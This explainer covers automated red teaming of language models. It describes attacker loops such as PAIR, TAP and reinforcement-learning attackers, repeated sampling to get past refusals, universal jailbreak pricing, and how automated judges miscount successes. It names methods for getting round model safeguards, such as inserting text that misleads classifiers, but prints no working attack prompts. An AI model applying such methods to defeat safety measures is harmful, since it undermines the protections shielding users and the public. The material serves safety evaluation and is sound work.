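# Automated attack discovery rates as evidence that an AI model is safe to release

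## How does an automated attacker work?

Automated red teaming uses software, usually an AI model, to search for inputs that make another AI system fail. Developers run these searches before releasing a model and publish some of the results, such as the share of attacks that succeeded, the number of separate flaws found, and the effort needed for the first success. These figures then serve as evidence for or against releasing the model.

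Red teaming is adversarial testing, in which the tester plays the opponent and looks for vulnerabilities. People did this to ordinary software long before they did it to language models. It complements the usual evaluations of a model's quality and, according to OpenAI's developer documentation page *Red teaming*, concentrates on misuse and high-risk interactions that those evaluations may not expose.

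### The target and the threat

The target system is the model together with its system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before each conversation), tools and safeguards. Safeguards are defences against misuse or hijacking, such as training the model to refuse, classifiers that screen and block text, monitoring, and account bans. Test results depend a good deal on which safeguards the testers leave on. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked three Anthropic models through a programming interface, without the system prompts, output filters and monitoring of a finished product. Franco expects these to lower the success of real attacks.

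A jailbreak is an input that a user writes to get a model to give help it should refuse. In a prompt injection, somebody attacks the user by hiding an instruction in an email, web page or file that an AI agent (a model that acts through tools) will read, in order to make the agent act against its user. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction, and adds that jailbreaks usually produce publicly harmful content, while injections harm specific users, for instance by leaking their data or deleting their files. Injections can also defeat safeguards. Government red-teamers got past early versions of Anthropic's classifiers by inserting text that misled the classifiers, according to the company's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

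Some jailbreaks work once, on one request. A universal jailbreak is one method that works, with little change, on most or all harmful requests in a test set, so an attacker who has one can stop searching for others. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks*, Anthropic challenged outside red-teamers to find a universal jailbreak when it introduced its "constitutional classifiers".

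Before testers can measure a discovery rate, they need a threat model, which specifies who the attacker is, what access, knowledge and budget they have, and what counts as success. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access: an attacker may be able to inspect the model's parameters and internal states, see only its outputs and their probabilities, or see only the finished text. Franco's attacker had the last and weakest kind of access, which is also what an ordinary outsider has.

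### The loop

Most automated attackers run the same cycle. The attacker starts with a goal, which is a specific bad outcome such as an answer to one forbidden question, and writes a prompt to obtain it. The software sends the prompt to the target and records the response. A judge (a person or, more often, another model) scores how far the response achieves the goal. The attacker then reads the response, and often the score, and revises the prompt. The cycle repeats until the attack succeeds or the budget runs out.

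*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes an automated attack in symbols. In slightly simplified form, an attacker A turns a goal g into a prompt p = A(g), the target M turns the prompt into a response y = M(p), and a judge R gives the response a score R(y). The attacker's task is to make R(M(A(g))) high. Changing the goals, the attacker or the judge can therefore change the attack discovery rate even if the target stays the same.

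Franco's campaign ran the cycle on 7,826 goals in ten categories of harm. The attackers were openly available models without refusal training, since a model that refuses harmful requests may also refuse to red-team. One method, PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), ran eight parallel streams of revision for up to twelve rounds. Another, TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), wrote several variants in each round, dropped those that scored badly and developed the rest, to a depth of three rounds. More than half of TAP's successes against the model Fable 5 came in the first round (247 of the 477 that Franco counts).

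A fast scorer guided these searches, and a panel of five other models later re-judged everything the scorer had flagged. The panel could throw out false successes, but it did not review the successes the scorer had missed, so Franco calls the published rates lower bounds.

An attempt is one try at a goal, but what counts as one try varies. In Franco's results, a whole TAP search counts as one attempt, so 7,826 goals give 7,826 attempts. In the part of the campaign that used fixed disguises for the request, each disguised prompt counts as one attempt, so the same goals under six disguises give 46,956. Any report of a rate per attempt has to state whether an attempt is a message, a conversation or an entire search.

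### Kinds of attacker

The simplest attacker replays a fixed set of known attacks without revising them and counts how many work. This static test is easy to repeat and identical for every target. Its weakness is that a fixed prompt never adjusts to the defence, whereas an attacker who reads the response can learn where the defence fails, as *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) explains.

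Adaptive attacks, which change in response to the target's behaviour, can succeed far more often than static ones. Franco's fixed disguises succeeded in 0.17% of attempts against the model Opus 4.8, and tree search succeeded in 8.52%. That comparison favours tree search, since each of its attempts contains several messages. But even if each of the 80 static successes had achieved a different goal, they would have covered only about 1% of the goals. Nasr and colleagues found a wider gap when they tested two defences against prompt injection that work by rewording or marking up the prompt. Static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, and an adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time.

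In repeated sampling, the attacker sends the same prompt many times, perhaps with small variations. Language models normally choose their words with some randomness, so a prompt that is refused nine times may be answered on the tenth. The probability of at least one success grows with the number of attempts. If the target is set to always pick its most likely next word, an identical prompt gets an identical response, so resending it does not help.

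In search by a prompted model, an existing language model acts as the attacker and runs the full loop, without being trained for the task. It receives a goal and instructions, and it only needs to be able to send prompts and read replies. PAIR and TAP work this way. More recent systems give the attacker much more freedom. *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026) describes one of them, Anthropic's Anvil, in which Claude searches for jailbreaks on its own.

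Reinforcement learning changes the attacker itself. The attacker makes many attempts and receives a reward whenever the judge marks one as successful. Training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely, so the attacker applies what worked on one goal to the next. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker trained this way alongside defender models that were rewarded for resisting it.

Attackers with access to a model's internals can also compute which small changes to the text would make a refusal less likely. One well-known method takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce a suffix of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). Nasr and colleagues consider such methods still unreliable against language models and generally recommend attacks that work directly on text.

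### Why attackers repeat themselves

An automated attacker trained with rewards only for success tends to settle on a single trick. Once one phrasing works, repeating it earns the full reward, while a new idea will probably fail and earn nothing. Beutel and colleagues describe the resulting successful attacks as "nearly identical". Simply asking a model for varied attacks produces plenty of variety but hardly any success. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes both failings as typical of automated red teaming at the time.

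Beutel and colleagues first used a language model to generate a large and varied list of goals, each with its own yes-or-no test of success. They then trained the attacker on a reward that multiplied several terms: whether the attack succeeded, how close it stayed to an example written for that goal, how far it differed from the attacker's own earlier attempts, and how short it was. Because the terms are multiplied, a successful attack that repeats an earlier one gets little reward. They included the length term because an attacker can make its prompts look varied by padding them with arbitrary text. Two attacks on different topics can also share a template, so the researchers removed the part of each attack's numerical representation that encoded its goal and compared what remained, which is roughly its style.

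On 654 held-out goals against GPT-4 Turbo, then a current OpenAI model, prompting alone succeeded 1% of the time. Training the attacker for success alone raised this to 96%, with a style diversity of 0.05 on a measure where zero means identical attacks. The full method succeeded 79% of the time, with a diversity of 0.48. The added variety therefore came with a lower success rate, though results also differed considerably between training runs.

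The judge behind these percentages was a general moderation filter, which checks whether a response is unsafe in any way. When Beutel and colleagues instead checked whether the response met the particular goal, the attacker trained only for success scored zero, and the multi-step attackers, including the full method, scored 3%. The 96% was therefore the rate of producing any response the filter flagged, by much the same route each time. Beutel and colleagues also warn that an attacker trained against an automated judge may find weaknesses in the judge instead of the target.

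An automated attacker that repeats one trick can reach a success rate near 100% by exploiting a single flaw. Once the developer fixes that flaw, the attacker's rate may fall close to zero, even if other flaws remain.

### A campaign in numbers

Suppose a developer runs a campaign, meaning a test of one system with a defined scope, with 100 goals and 50 attempts at each. Each attempt is a conversation of four requests, and the attacker makes all 50 attempts at a goal even if an early one succeeds. That makes 5,000 attempts and 20,000 requests. The judge confirms 60 successes across 12 goals. A reviewer reads those 60 conversations and finds that the attacker succeeded with three tricks. The first produced 48 successes on nine goals, the second produced nine successes on two goals, and the third produced three successes on one goal.

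| Figure | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Successes per attempt | 1.2% | 60 of 5,000 attempts |
| Goals broken | 12% | 12 of 100 goals |
| Distinct flaws | 3 | the reviewer's sorting of the 60 successes |
| Requests to first success | 36 | median over the 12 broken goals: nine attempts of four requests |
| Requests per success | 333 | 20,000 requests for 60 successes |

If an automated attacker makes 50 attempts at each of 100 goals and succeeds 60 times across 12 of them, the developer could accurately report the attack success rate as 1.2% of attempts or 12% of goals. Many real campaigns save money by stopping work on a goal as soon as an attempt succeeds. The 88 unbroken goals would still take 4,400 attempts, but if the 12 broken ones took 150 in total, there would be 12 successes in 4,550 attempts, or 0.26%. The rate per attempt would fall by more than three quarters even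 though the target is the same.

The other rows also need careful interpretation. Another reviewer might split the most common trick into two and report four flaws instead of three. The median of 36 requests covers only the goals the attacker achieved. For the other 88, we know only that 200 requests were not enough.

### From lists of problems to percentages

Early red teaming of AI models produced few such figures. When OpenAI brought in outside experts to test its image generator DALL·E 2 in early 2022, the work was mostly manual. Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) describes how manual testing becomes quantitative. Experts first define a threat and probe the model for it ad hoc. As they come to understand the problem, they standardise their inputs, and a language model then generates hundreds or thousands of variations, whose results can be counted.

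The counts did not at first agree on what they counted. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, found at least nine distinct evaluation set-ups in earlier papers on automated red teaming. One setting that nobody had standardised, the length of the response the target generates before scoring, could change the success rate by up to 30%. Their benchmark fixed that length at 512 tokens, supplied 510 harmful behaviours to serve as goals, and trained a classifier to act as judge for most of them. It also fixed a definition. For a behaviour y, an attack method that generates N test cases x₁ … x_N, and a target f,

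ASR = (1/N) Σ c(f(xᵢ), y),

where c is 1 if the judge finds the behaviour in the response and 0 if it does not. ASR, the attack success rate, is then the share of test cases that worked. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) credits HarmBench with a clearly specified threat model and a reproducible scoring pipeline, where many earlier datasets had used ad hoc metrics.

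Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences. Every attack did badly against at least one model, and every model did badly against at least one attack. This result is useful to researchers comparing methods on a common list of goals. A developer about to release a model has a harder problem, because attackers will have their own goals, and some will use methods that no campaign has tried and keep trying for longer than the campaign could. The developer needs to know what a discovery rate of 12%, or of zero, establishes about whether the model is safe to release.

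## What does an attack success rate measure?

If an attacker succeeds on 12 of 100 goals, the attack success rate is 12%. People can agree on that result and still disagree about whether a developer can use it as evidence about something wider. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends reading AI safety evaluations like any other experiment, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims the measurement supports. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, work through both questions for attack success rates.

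### The probability behind the rate

Chouldechova and colleagues start from a clinical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. These figures describe the patients in the trial, but doctors want to know about future patients, so they treat the 65% as an estimate of the survival probability in a wider population. Calling the new treatment superior is a further step, because side effects and price may matter too. A developer takes the same two steps when it goes from "the attacker succeeded on 12% of our goals" to "attackers will succeed on about 12% of goals", and then to "the model is safe enough".

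What the rate estimates is an attack success probability, and three choices define it. The success criteria specify which responses count as a success. The goal distribution specifies which bad outcomes attackers want and how often they want each one. The conditions cover the attacker's access, resources and information. The developer also needs a rule for combining results, for instance whether one success in ten attempts is enough to count a goal as broken. For a single attempt per goal, with attacker A, target M and goal g as before, the probability is

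α = P[s(M(A(g)), g) = 1], with g drawn from the goal distribution,

where s is 1 if the response really meets the success criteria and 0 if it does not.

A campaign can only approximate α because it uses a finite list of goals instead of the full distribution and a judge instead of s. A larger campaign reduces random error, but its success rate may still converge on the wrong probability. Suppose an attacker succeeds on 30% of cybersecurity goals and 2% of biological ones. The success rate is 16% if the list has equal numbers of each, and 4.8% if it has nine biological goals for every cybersecurity goal. Both rates are accurate for their lists, so the developer has to choose between them by deciding which attackers the rate should represent.

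### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for a meaningful comparison. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing. A trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail this requirement, however many patients it recruited. The second, measurement validity, is that each campaign measures the probability it is supposed to measure. The goals have to represent the intended distribution, and the judge has to apply the intended criteria about equally well to every target.

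Goal lists can fail the second requirement badly. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a benchmark for which Chu and colleagues had written 160 requests, each meant to violate the usage policies of major AI providers. Models complied with 31% to 52% of them on the first try without a jailbreak, and with 80% to 94% in some categories. But the list included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying with only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy. They judged seven to be borderline and two plainly allowed. A high rate on such a list largely measures how often models answer acceptable questions.

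Failures of conceptual coherence are harder to spot, because they often hide in the number of attempts.

### What repetition does to a rate

Suppose each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 1% and k = 392, this comes to 98%, so an attack that rarely works on a single attempt will nearly always work at least once in 392 attempts.

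The number 392 comes from a comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an older open model. Huang and colleagues reported that their method, generation exploitation, succeeded on 89% of goals, while GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) succeeded on 31%. Generation exploitation varies the settings that control how randomly a model chooses its words. Huang and colleagues took eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per goal, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one for the judge. GCG uses a model's internals to compute a suffix for the prompt. They ran it for 500 optimisation steps and took one response at the end.

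Generation exploitation had 392 chances per goal, while GCG had one. Generation exploitation may still be the better attack, but its 89% success rate against GCG's 31% is no evidence that it is. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also give GCG 392 chances, using the suffixes it produces as it runs.

They then tested how much of the high rate came from the settings and how much from the repetition. They used the same 100 harmful prompts, the MaliciousInstruct set, on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat. They collected 49 responses to each prompt under each of the 49 settings and scored the results in two ways. The one-shot rate, the chance that a single response succeeds, stayed around 20% under almost every setting and changed only at the highest temperatures (a higher temperature makes unlikely words more likely). But the share of prompts with at least one success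 in 49 responses rose as the settings became more random.

This happened because more randomness lowered the chance of success for many individual prompts but raised it from practically zero to slightly above zero for others. These changes roughly cancel in a one-shot average, but not over 49 attempts. By the formula, a prompt whose success rate per attempt rises from 0% to 2% goes from never succeeding to succeeding at least once 63% of the time, while a prompt whose rate falls from 90% to 70% still succeeds at least once practically every time.

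Simply repeating a request is also a surprisingly strong attack. In the benchmark by Chu and colleagues, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had an 88% success rate against Llama 2 7B Chat with about 50 attempts per goal, while sending the unmodified request once had a 31% success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each unmodified request 50 times at a high temperature and succeeded on 83%. Most of the difference between 31% and 88% therefore came from the repeated attempts rather than the jailbreak method. The five-point gap between 83% and 88% means little because the two studies used different judges. None of these percentages is a good measure of danger, since many of the 160 requests were harmless.

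These models are several generations old, and a leading model today is unlikely to have a one-shot rate of 20% on plainly harmful requests. The arithmetic still applies, but it assumes that attempts are independent and that p stays fixed. If an attacker learns from refusals, p rises over time and the formula understates their chances. It overstates them if the developer bans the account after the tenth suspicious message, because the attacker can't make an eleventh attempt.

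### How an average hides risk

Two models could each have an average attack success rate of 1% per attempt. In one, every attempt has a 1% chance of success, whatever the goal. In the other, attempts always succeed on 1% of goals and never on the rest. The table adds an intermediate case and shows the share of goals on which an attacker would succeed at least once as the number of attempts per goal increases.

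| Attempts per goal | Every goal breaks 1% of the time | Half the goals break 2% of the time, half never | 1% of goals always break, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.1% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% | 1% |
| 392 | 98% | 50% | 1% |

The outer columns show the two extremes. If the one-attempt rate is r and attempts are independent, the share of goals broken within k attempts can range from r to 1 − (1 − r)ᵏ. The share is highest when the weakness is spread evenly across goals, because further attempts at a goal that has already broken do not increase it. A one-attempt rate therefore puts only loose limits on what a persistent attacker can do.

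Either of the two models could be the more dangerous one. Someone willing to make 100 attempts will succeed on most goals against the evenly weak model, but will usually leave a long trail of refused requests that monitoring can catch. The model with a few total failures complies with its 1% of goals on the first message, leaving no such trail. If those goals are the most harmful on the list, most developers would prefer the evenly weak model. But a failure that occurs every time is easy to reproduce and so easier to repair.

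A campaign that makes one attempt at each goal will find about one success per 100 goals whether the model always fails on 1% of goals or fails 1% of the time on every goal. A developer can tell these cases apart by resending each successful attack 20 times. An attack that always works will succeed all 20 times, while one that works 1% of the time will usually not succeed again. This takes few extra attempts, because only the successful attacks need to be resent.

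### Five units and their attackers

Testers report discovery rates in at least five units. Each unit suits a different kind of attacker, and if testers stop working on a goal after the first success, this affects the rate differently in each unit.

| Unit | Attacker it fits | Effect of stopping at the first success |
|---|---|---|
| Successes per attempt | Somebody who tries once and gives up | Lowers the pooled rate if some goals are easier than others |
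| Goals broken within k attempts | Somebody with one aim and a budget of k attempts | None, if every unbroken goal still gets all k attempts |
| Distinct flaws | A community that pools its discoveries | Lowers the count, because a second flaw on the same goal stays hidden |
| Requests or hours to first success | Somebody who will continue until it works | None on broken goals, but leaving out the unbroken ones makes attacks look too quick |
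| Money per working attack | Somebody with a budget and a choice of targets | Changes the quantity from the average cost of a discovery to the cost of the first |

In the campaign of 100 goals described earlier, stopping early cut the rate per attempt from 1.2% to 0.26%. The size of the drop depends on how much the goals vary in difficulty. If all the goals were equally hard, stopping early would not change the pooled rate. If attacks succeeded on 50% of attempts at half the goals and never succeeded at the other half, with up to 50 attempts per goal, stopping early would cut the rate from 25% to 1.9%.

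Averaging each goal's own rate does not solve the problem, because a goal achieved on the first attempt scores 100% even if the attacker was lucky. If every goal had a 1% chance of success per attempt and the attacker stopped at the first success or after 50 attempts, this average would be about 4%. The safest course is to publish the number of attempts and successes for every goal, so that readers can compute whichever rate they need. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published definitions of attack success rates were often ambiguous and that the accompanying code often omitted the calculation. Such problems often can't be corrected later without detailed logs.

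The rate per attempt also depends on how many messages an attempt contains. Cisco's *proprietary problems* (2026) proposes that developers publish success rates for single messages and for longer conversations side by side, and that somebody manually review any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 percentage points.

Time to first success is useful because it can still change after the success rate has reached its ceiling. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute jailbroke every system it tested, so there was no progress as measured by the share of systems broken. But over six months, the time needed for a jailbreak rose from ten minutes to seven hours for some models, a 42-fold increase in the attacker's effort. Davies also reports that jailbreaks for biological misuse took five hours, while those for other harmful content took ten minutes. An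 average over all goals would have obscured this difference.

Hours are a flawed measure because they depend on who is attacking. A less skilled attacker might need weeks, and a better automated one might need minutes. Leaving out goals that were never broken also understates the effort required. In the same campaign of 100 goals, including them would raise the median from 36 requests to more than 200.

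Measuring the effort behind an attack in money makes different kinds of effort comparable, and the result is easy to explain to people who do not work on AI. But the cost of an attack also depends on factors unrelated to safeguards. If a provider halves the price of access to its model, every attack on that model gets cheaper, and a developer comparing costs from different months might wrongly conclude that the defences had weakened.

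### The price of a reliable jailbreak

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, uses money as the main unit of its AI Security Leaderboard, launched in July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) broke known jailbreaks down into 67 components, which combine into more than 100 million possible attacks. They drew 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand. The attacks were meant to get models to comply with 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cybersecurity.

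An attack counts as a universal jailbreak if it succeeds on at least 75% of the goals in a domain. Running every attack on every goal would have cost too much, so Timm and colleagues screened the attacks in stages. They first tried each attack on eight goals per domain and kept those that succeeded on at least four. They tried the remaining attacks on 24 new goals and kept those that succeeded on at least half, then ran these on all 72 goals. This screening discards few universal jailbreaks. By the binomial formula, an attack that works on 75% of goals has a 97% chance of passing the first stage, while one that works on 10% of goals has a chance of about 0.5%.

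| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The differences between models are far too large to be artifacts of the method, but the second column of results is a reason for caution about the dollar figures. Against Grok 4.5, 6% of the random attacks and 77% of the expert attacks were universal jailbreaks. The $58 price therefore applies to an attacker who has FAR.AI's toolkit but does not know which parts of it work. An experienced attacker would pay less per discovery, and an attacker without the toolkit would first have to build one. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) acknowledges both points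 and adds that the absence of a universal jailbreak does not certify a model as secure.

The price can also be calculated in more than one way. The $58 is the total spent on random search against Grok 4.5, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. A real attacker needs only one, so Timm and colleagues also modelled an attacker who screens candidates on eight goals, tests the survivors on about 100, and stops at the first that passes. For Grok 4.5 in cybersecurity, this average is $24, while the modelled attacker pays $206 with screening and $954 without it. The price of breaking one model in one domain therefore varies 40-fold depending on the definition. Of the four domains in which Grok broke, cybersecurity is the cheapest by average cost but the most expensive by modelled cost.

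Timm and colleagues raise the modelled cost when the successful attacks resemble each other, reasoning that ten variations on one trick are harder to find than ten unrelated tricks. This seems doubtful for the attacker they describe, who tries candidates in random order. If 63 candidates in 1,000 work, that attacker will need about 16 tries on average whether or not the 63 are alike. Resemblance matters more to the developer, who may be able to remove ten variations with one fix.

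The ranking of the models is more robust than the cost estimates. When Timm and colleagues varied the screening rules, the 75% threshold and the strictness of the final test, Grok 4.5 was still the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the other two models still had no universal jailbreak. The test cannot rank those two against each other because their figure of over $14,000 is a statistical lower bound, which is identical for every combination of model and domain that did not break, including Grok 4.5 in biology.

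All 1,500 attacks were static. Timm and colleagues left out attackers that adapt, because running an adaptive search for every attack and goal would have been too expensive. They also note that adaptive methods can be especially effective against the most robust targets. The leaderboard is therefore most informative about weak models, since a model that a $58 random search can break has a serious problem regardless of how it would fare against adaptive attacks.

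### The chance of one break

The security company Gray Swan takes nearly the opposite approach. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* went online on December 1, 2026 with 17 benchmarks (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Two of the benchmarks cover misuse of models for chemical and biological weapons. These two test 54 models with single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks, and the score is the chance that a model breaks within one attempt. Gray Swan gets its attacks from public competitions with cash prizes and keeps the benchmark items private to keep them out of training data.

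| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These scores apply to an attacker who picks up one jailbreak, tries it once and gives up. For a more persistent attacker, they give only the loose limits derived above. If attempts are independent, GPT-6.2 Astra's 1.4% is consistent with an attacker breaking anywhere from 1.4% to 51% of the chemical goals within 50 attempts at each, and Gemini 4 Neon's 5.7% is consistent with 5.7% to 95%. Because these ranges overlap, the model with the better score could in principle be the weaker one against a persistent attacker. Reporting the share of goals broken within 50 attempts as well would remove most of this uncertainty.

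In an attack competition, the average success rate per message doesn't show how well the typical contestant did, or the best ones. In the figures that Gray Swan lists under its newest competition, Hazard Hunt November '26, 4,508 contestants sent 5.7 million messages, an average of over 1,200 each, and 2.8% of the messages produced a break. If every message had the same 2.8% chance, someone who sent just 100 would succeed at least once 94% of the time. In fact only 1,179 people, or 26%, ever broke anything. Some of the others probably gave up after a few messages, but skill must also have been very unevenly distributed, since successful contestants averaged 133 breaks each.

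Timm and colleagues and Gray Swan could reach opposite verdicts on the same model without either making a mistake. If every known jailbreak worked on a different 3% of goals, the model would have no universal jailbreaks on FAR.AI's test and would score 3% on Gray Swan's. Another model might resist 999 jailbreaks in 1,000 completely but give way to the last one on 80% of goals. An attacker who picked a jailbreak at random would have a 0.08% chance of a break within one attempt, which would look excellent beside the scores above. FAR.AI's random search would count one universal jailbreak if it happened to draw the one that works. Once somebody published that jailbreak, everyone who read it would have an 80% chance of a break within one attempt.

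## What counts as a successful attack?

Two judges can disagree about the same response, so an apparent improvement between studies can come from a change of judge, as Mu points out in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026).

### How judges decide

The simplest method is to check the response against a list of refusal phrases. If the response does not begin with something like "I'm sorry", the attack counts as a success. This check takes almost no computation and always gives the same result for the same response, but it counts evasive and meaningless answers as successes. It also misses some real successes, because a model may apologize first and then answer anyway.

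A moderation filter, like the one Beutel and colleagues used, checks only for harmful text. It can flag a toxic response that doesn't answer the request and miss a dangerous answer written in a neutral tone. In *MultiBreak* (2026), the filter Llama Guard marked many harmless answers as unsafe. A GPT-based judge made far fewer such errors but agreed with human reviewers less often overall.

Many recent studies give a language model the attack's goal and the target's response and ask it whether the attack succeeded. JailbreakBench asks for a single verdict, while other methods use a rubric to break the decision into parts. StrongReject first asks whether the response is a refusal, then rates how specific and convincing it is. JADES splits the harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each. A rubric makes it harder for an answer to pass just by sounding compliant,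 but a judge that doesn't know the subject can still give full marks to a detailed, confident answer that is wrong.

A panel of models can outvote one member's mistake if the others do not share it. Franco's five-judge panel confirmed that 8.52% of tree searches against Opus 4.8 succeeded. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), an earlier version of that study, used three judges and reported a success rate of about 11% for the strongest attack, though other details may also have changed between versions.

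Researchers usually test automated judges against human reviewers, who are slow and do not always agree. Timm and colleagues had members of their red team label 600 responses to harmful requests, and a second person also labelled a fifth of them. Agreement was 0.80 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The reviewers were not chemists or biologists. For technical requests, their instructions asked whether a response was specific enough for an expert to check, so their labels do not show whether it was correct.

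### How often judges err

Mu ran six automated judges on two datasets, totalling 730 responses that humans had already labelled. Five of the judges need a general-purpose language model, and Mu used the same one for all five, so the differences between them come mainly from the method. The harder dataset has 330 responses from GPT-4o mini, with outright refusals removed. Human reviewers had labelled 73 of these as successful attacks. The counts below follow from Mu's published percentages.

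| Judge | Responses flagged as successes | Real successes among them | False successes | Real successes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | 77 | 67 | 10 | 6 |
| StrongReject | 80 | 65 | 15 | 8 |
| JailbreakBench | 85 | 55 | 30 | 18 |

JailbreakBench's accuracy here was 85.5%, but a judge that labeled every attack a failure would have scored 78%. Its total of 85 successes was close to the true 73 only because 30 false successes more than offset 18 missed ones. About a third of the 85 were false, which would have misled a developer using them to find flaws to repair.

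JADES also came first on the other dataset, where it wrongly counted 5.8% of failed attacks as successes. Its makers compiled that dataset, but the makers of a rival judge compiled the harder one, so favouritism probably doesn't explain its lead. A more serious limitation is that all 730 responses came from older models.

Timm and colleagues tested a judge that combines three GPT-5.4-mini scores for how far a response complies, how relevant it is, and how much of a rubric it covers. A response counts as a success only if all three scores pass a threshold. Measured against human labels, the judge counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of successful ones. The share it missed ranged from 11.4% in cybersecurity to 33% in biology.

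The judge may miss even more jailbreaks in practice. Timm and colleagues chose equal numbers of flagged and unflagged responses for Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two models in the sample that broke often. If most responses in a full campaign go unflagged, this sample underrepresents the responses that could be missed jailbreaks. For Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, they drew 100 responses each at random. Those models rarely break, so the random samples can't show much about how many of their jailbreaks the judge misses.

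A judge that is equally accurate on two models can still distort a comparison between them if it makes different kinds of errors on each. Chouldechova and colleagues construct an example in which half of all attempts succeed against each model and the judge is 80% accurate on both. On one model, the judge catches 76% of successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes, which gives a measured success rate of 46%. On the other, it catches 90% of successes and wrongly counts 30% of failures, which gives 60%.

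Chouldechova and colleagues also collected real cases of judge errors. Two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely for compliance. Attacks that use strings of nonsense characters may make a model ramble, and common judges sometimes count the rambling as success. Huang and colleagues had to filter out responses that consisted only of control markers, because their judge had flagged them. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend that testers report a judge's error rates separately for each target and attack method.

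### Correcting a rate for judge error

Two figures describe a judge's errors. Sensitivity is the share of real successes it catches, and specificity is the share of real failures it correctly rejects. If p is the true success rate, then on average

observed rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p).

Suppose an attacker makes 10,000 attempts and 10 succeed, a true rate of 0.1%. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity catches nine of the ten. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 9,990 failures, or about 100 responses. The measured total is about 109 successes, nearly 11 times the true number, and only one in 12 flagged responses is a real success. The same judge gives a measured rate much closer to the true one when attacks often succeed. If the true rate were 20%, the measured rate would be 18.8%.

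Solving the formula for p gives a correction:

p = (observed rate − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With the observed rate of 1.09%, this correction returns the true 0.1%, but it is accurate only if the tester knows the specificity almost exactly. If the tester believes it is 99.1%, the corrected rate doubles to 0.21%, and at 98.9% it is negative. Measuring specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point would take about 38,000 hand-labelled failures, nearly four times as many as the whole campaign produced. When rates are low, reviewers should therefore check every flagged response, because reading the 109 flagged here is far less work and removes the false successes directly.

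Confirming hits doesn't find the successes that the judge missed, so reviewers also need to read a sample of the 9,891 responses it rejected. In this example only one of them is a real success, but the reviewers don't know that. If there were 59, a random sample of 500 would include at least one 95% of the time. So even if reviewers find no successes in a sample of 500, there could still be several dozen among the rejected responses, which is more than the campaign confirmed. Reviewers can learn more from the same effort by concentrating on responses that the judge came close to flagging, as long as they record how they chose them and weight the results accordingly.

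Missed successes can also matter when attacks work often, if the test has a pass mark, such as FAR.AI's 75% for universal jailbreaks. If the judge misses a third of real jailbreaks in biology, an attack that works on every biological goal will score about 67% on average and usually fail. The judge probably misses fewer answers from the strongest attacks, since ten expert attacks on Grok 4.3 reached the mark in biology. Even so, the finding that Grok 4.5 has no universal jailbreak in biology is weaker evidence than it seems. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have undercounted jailbreaks. They argue that their ranking of the models still holds because error rates were similar across them, which seems right for Grok and Gemini.

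### Answers that are no use

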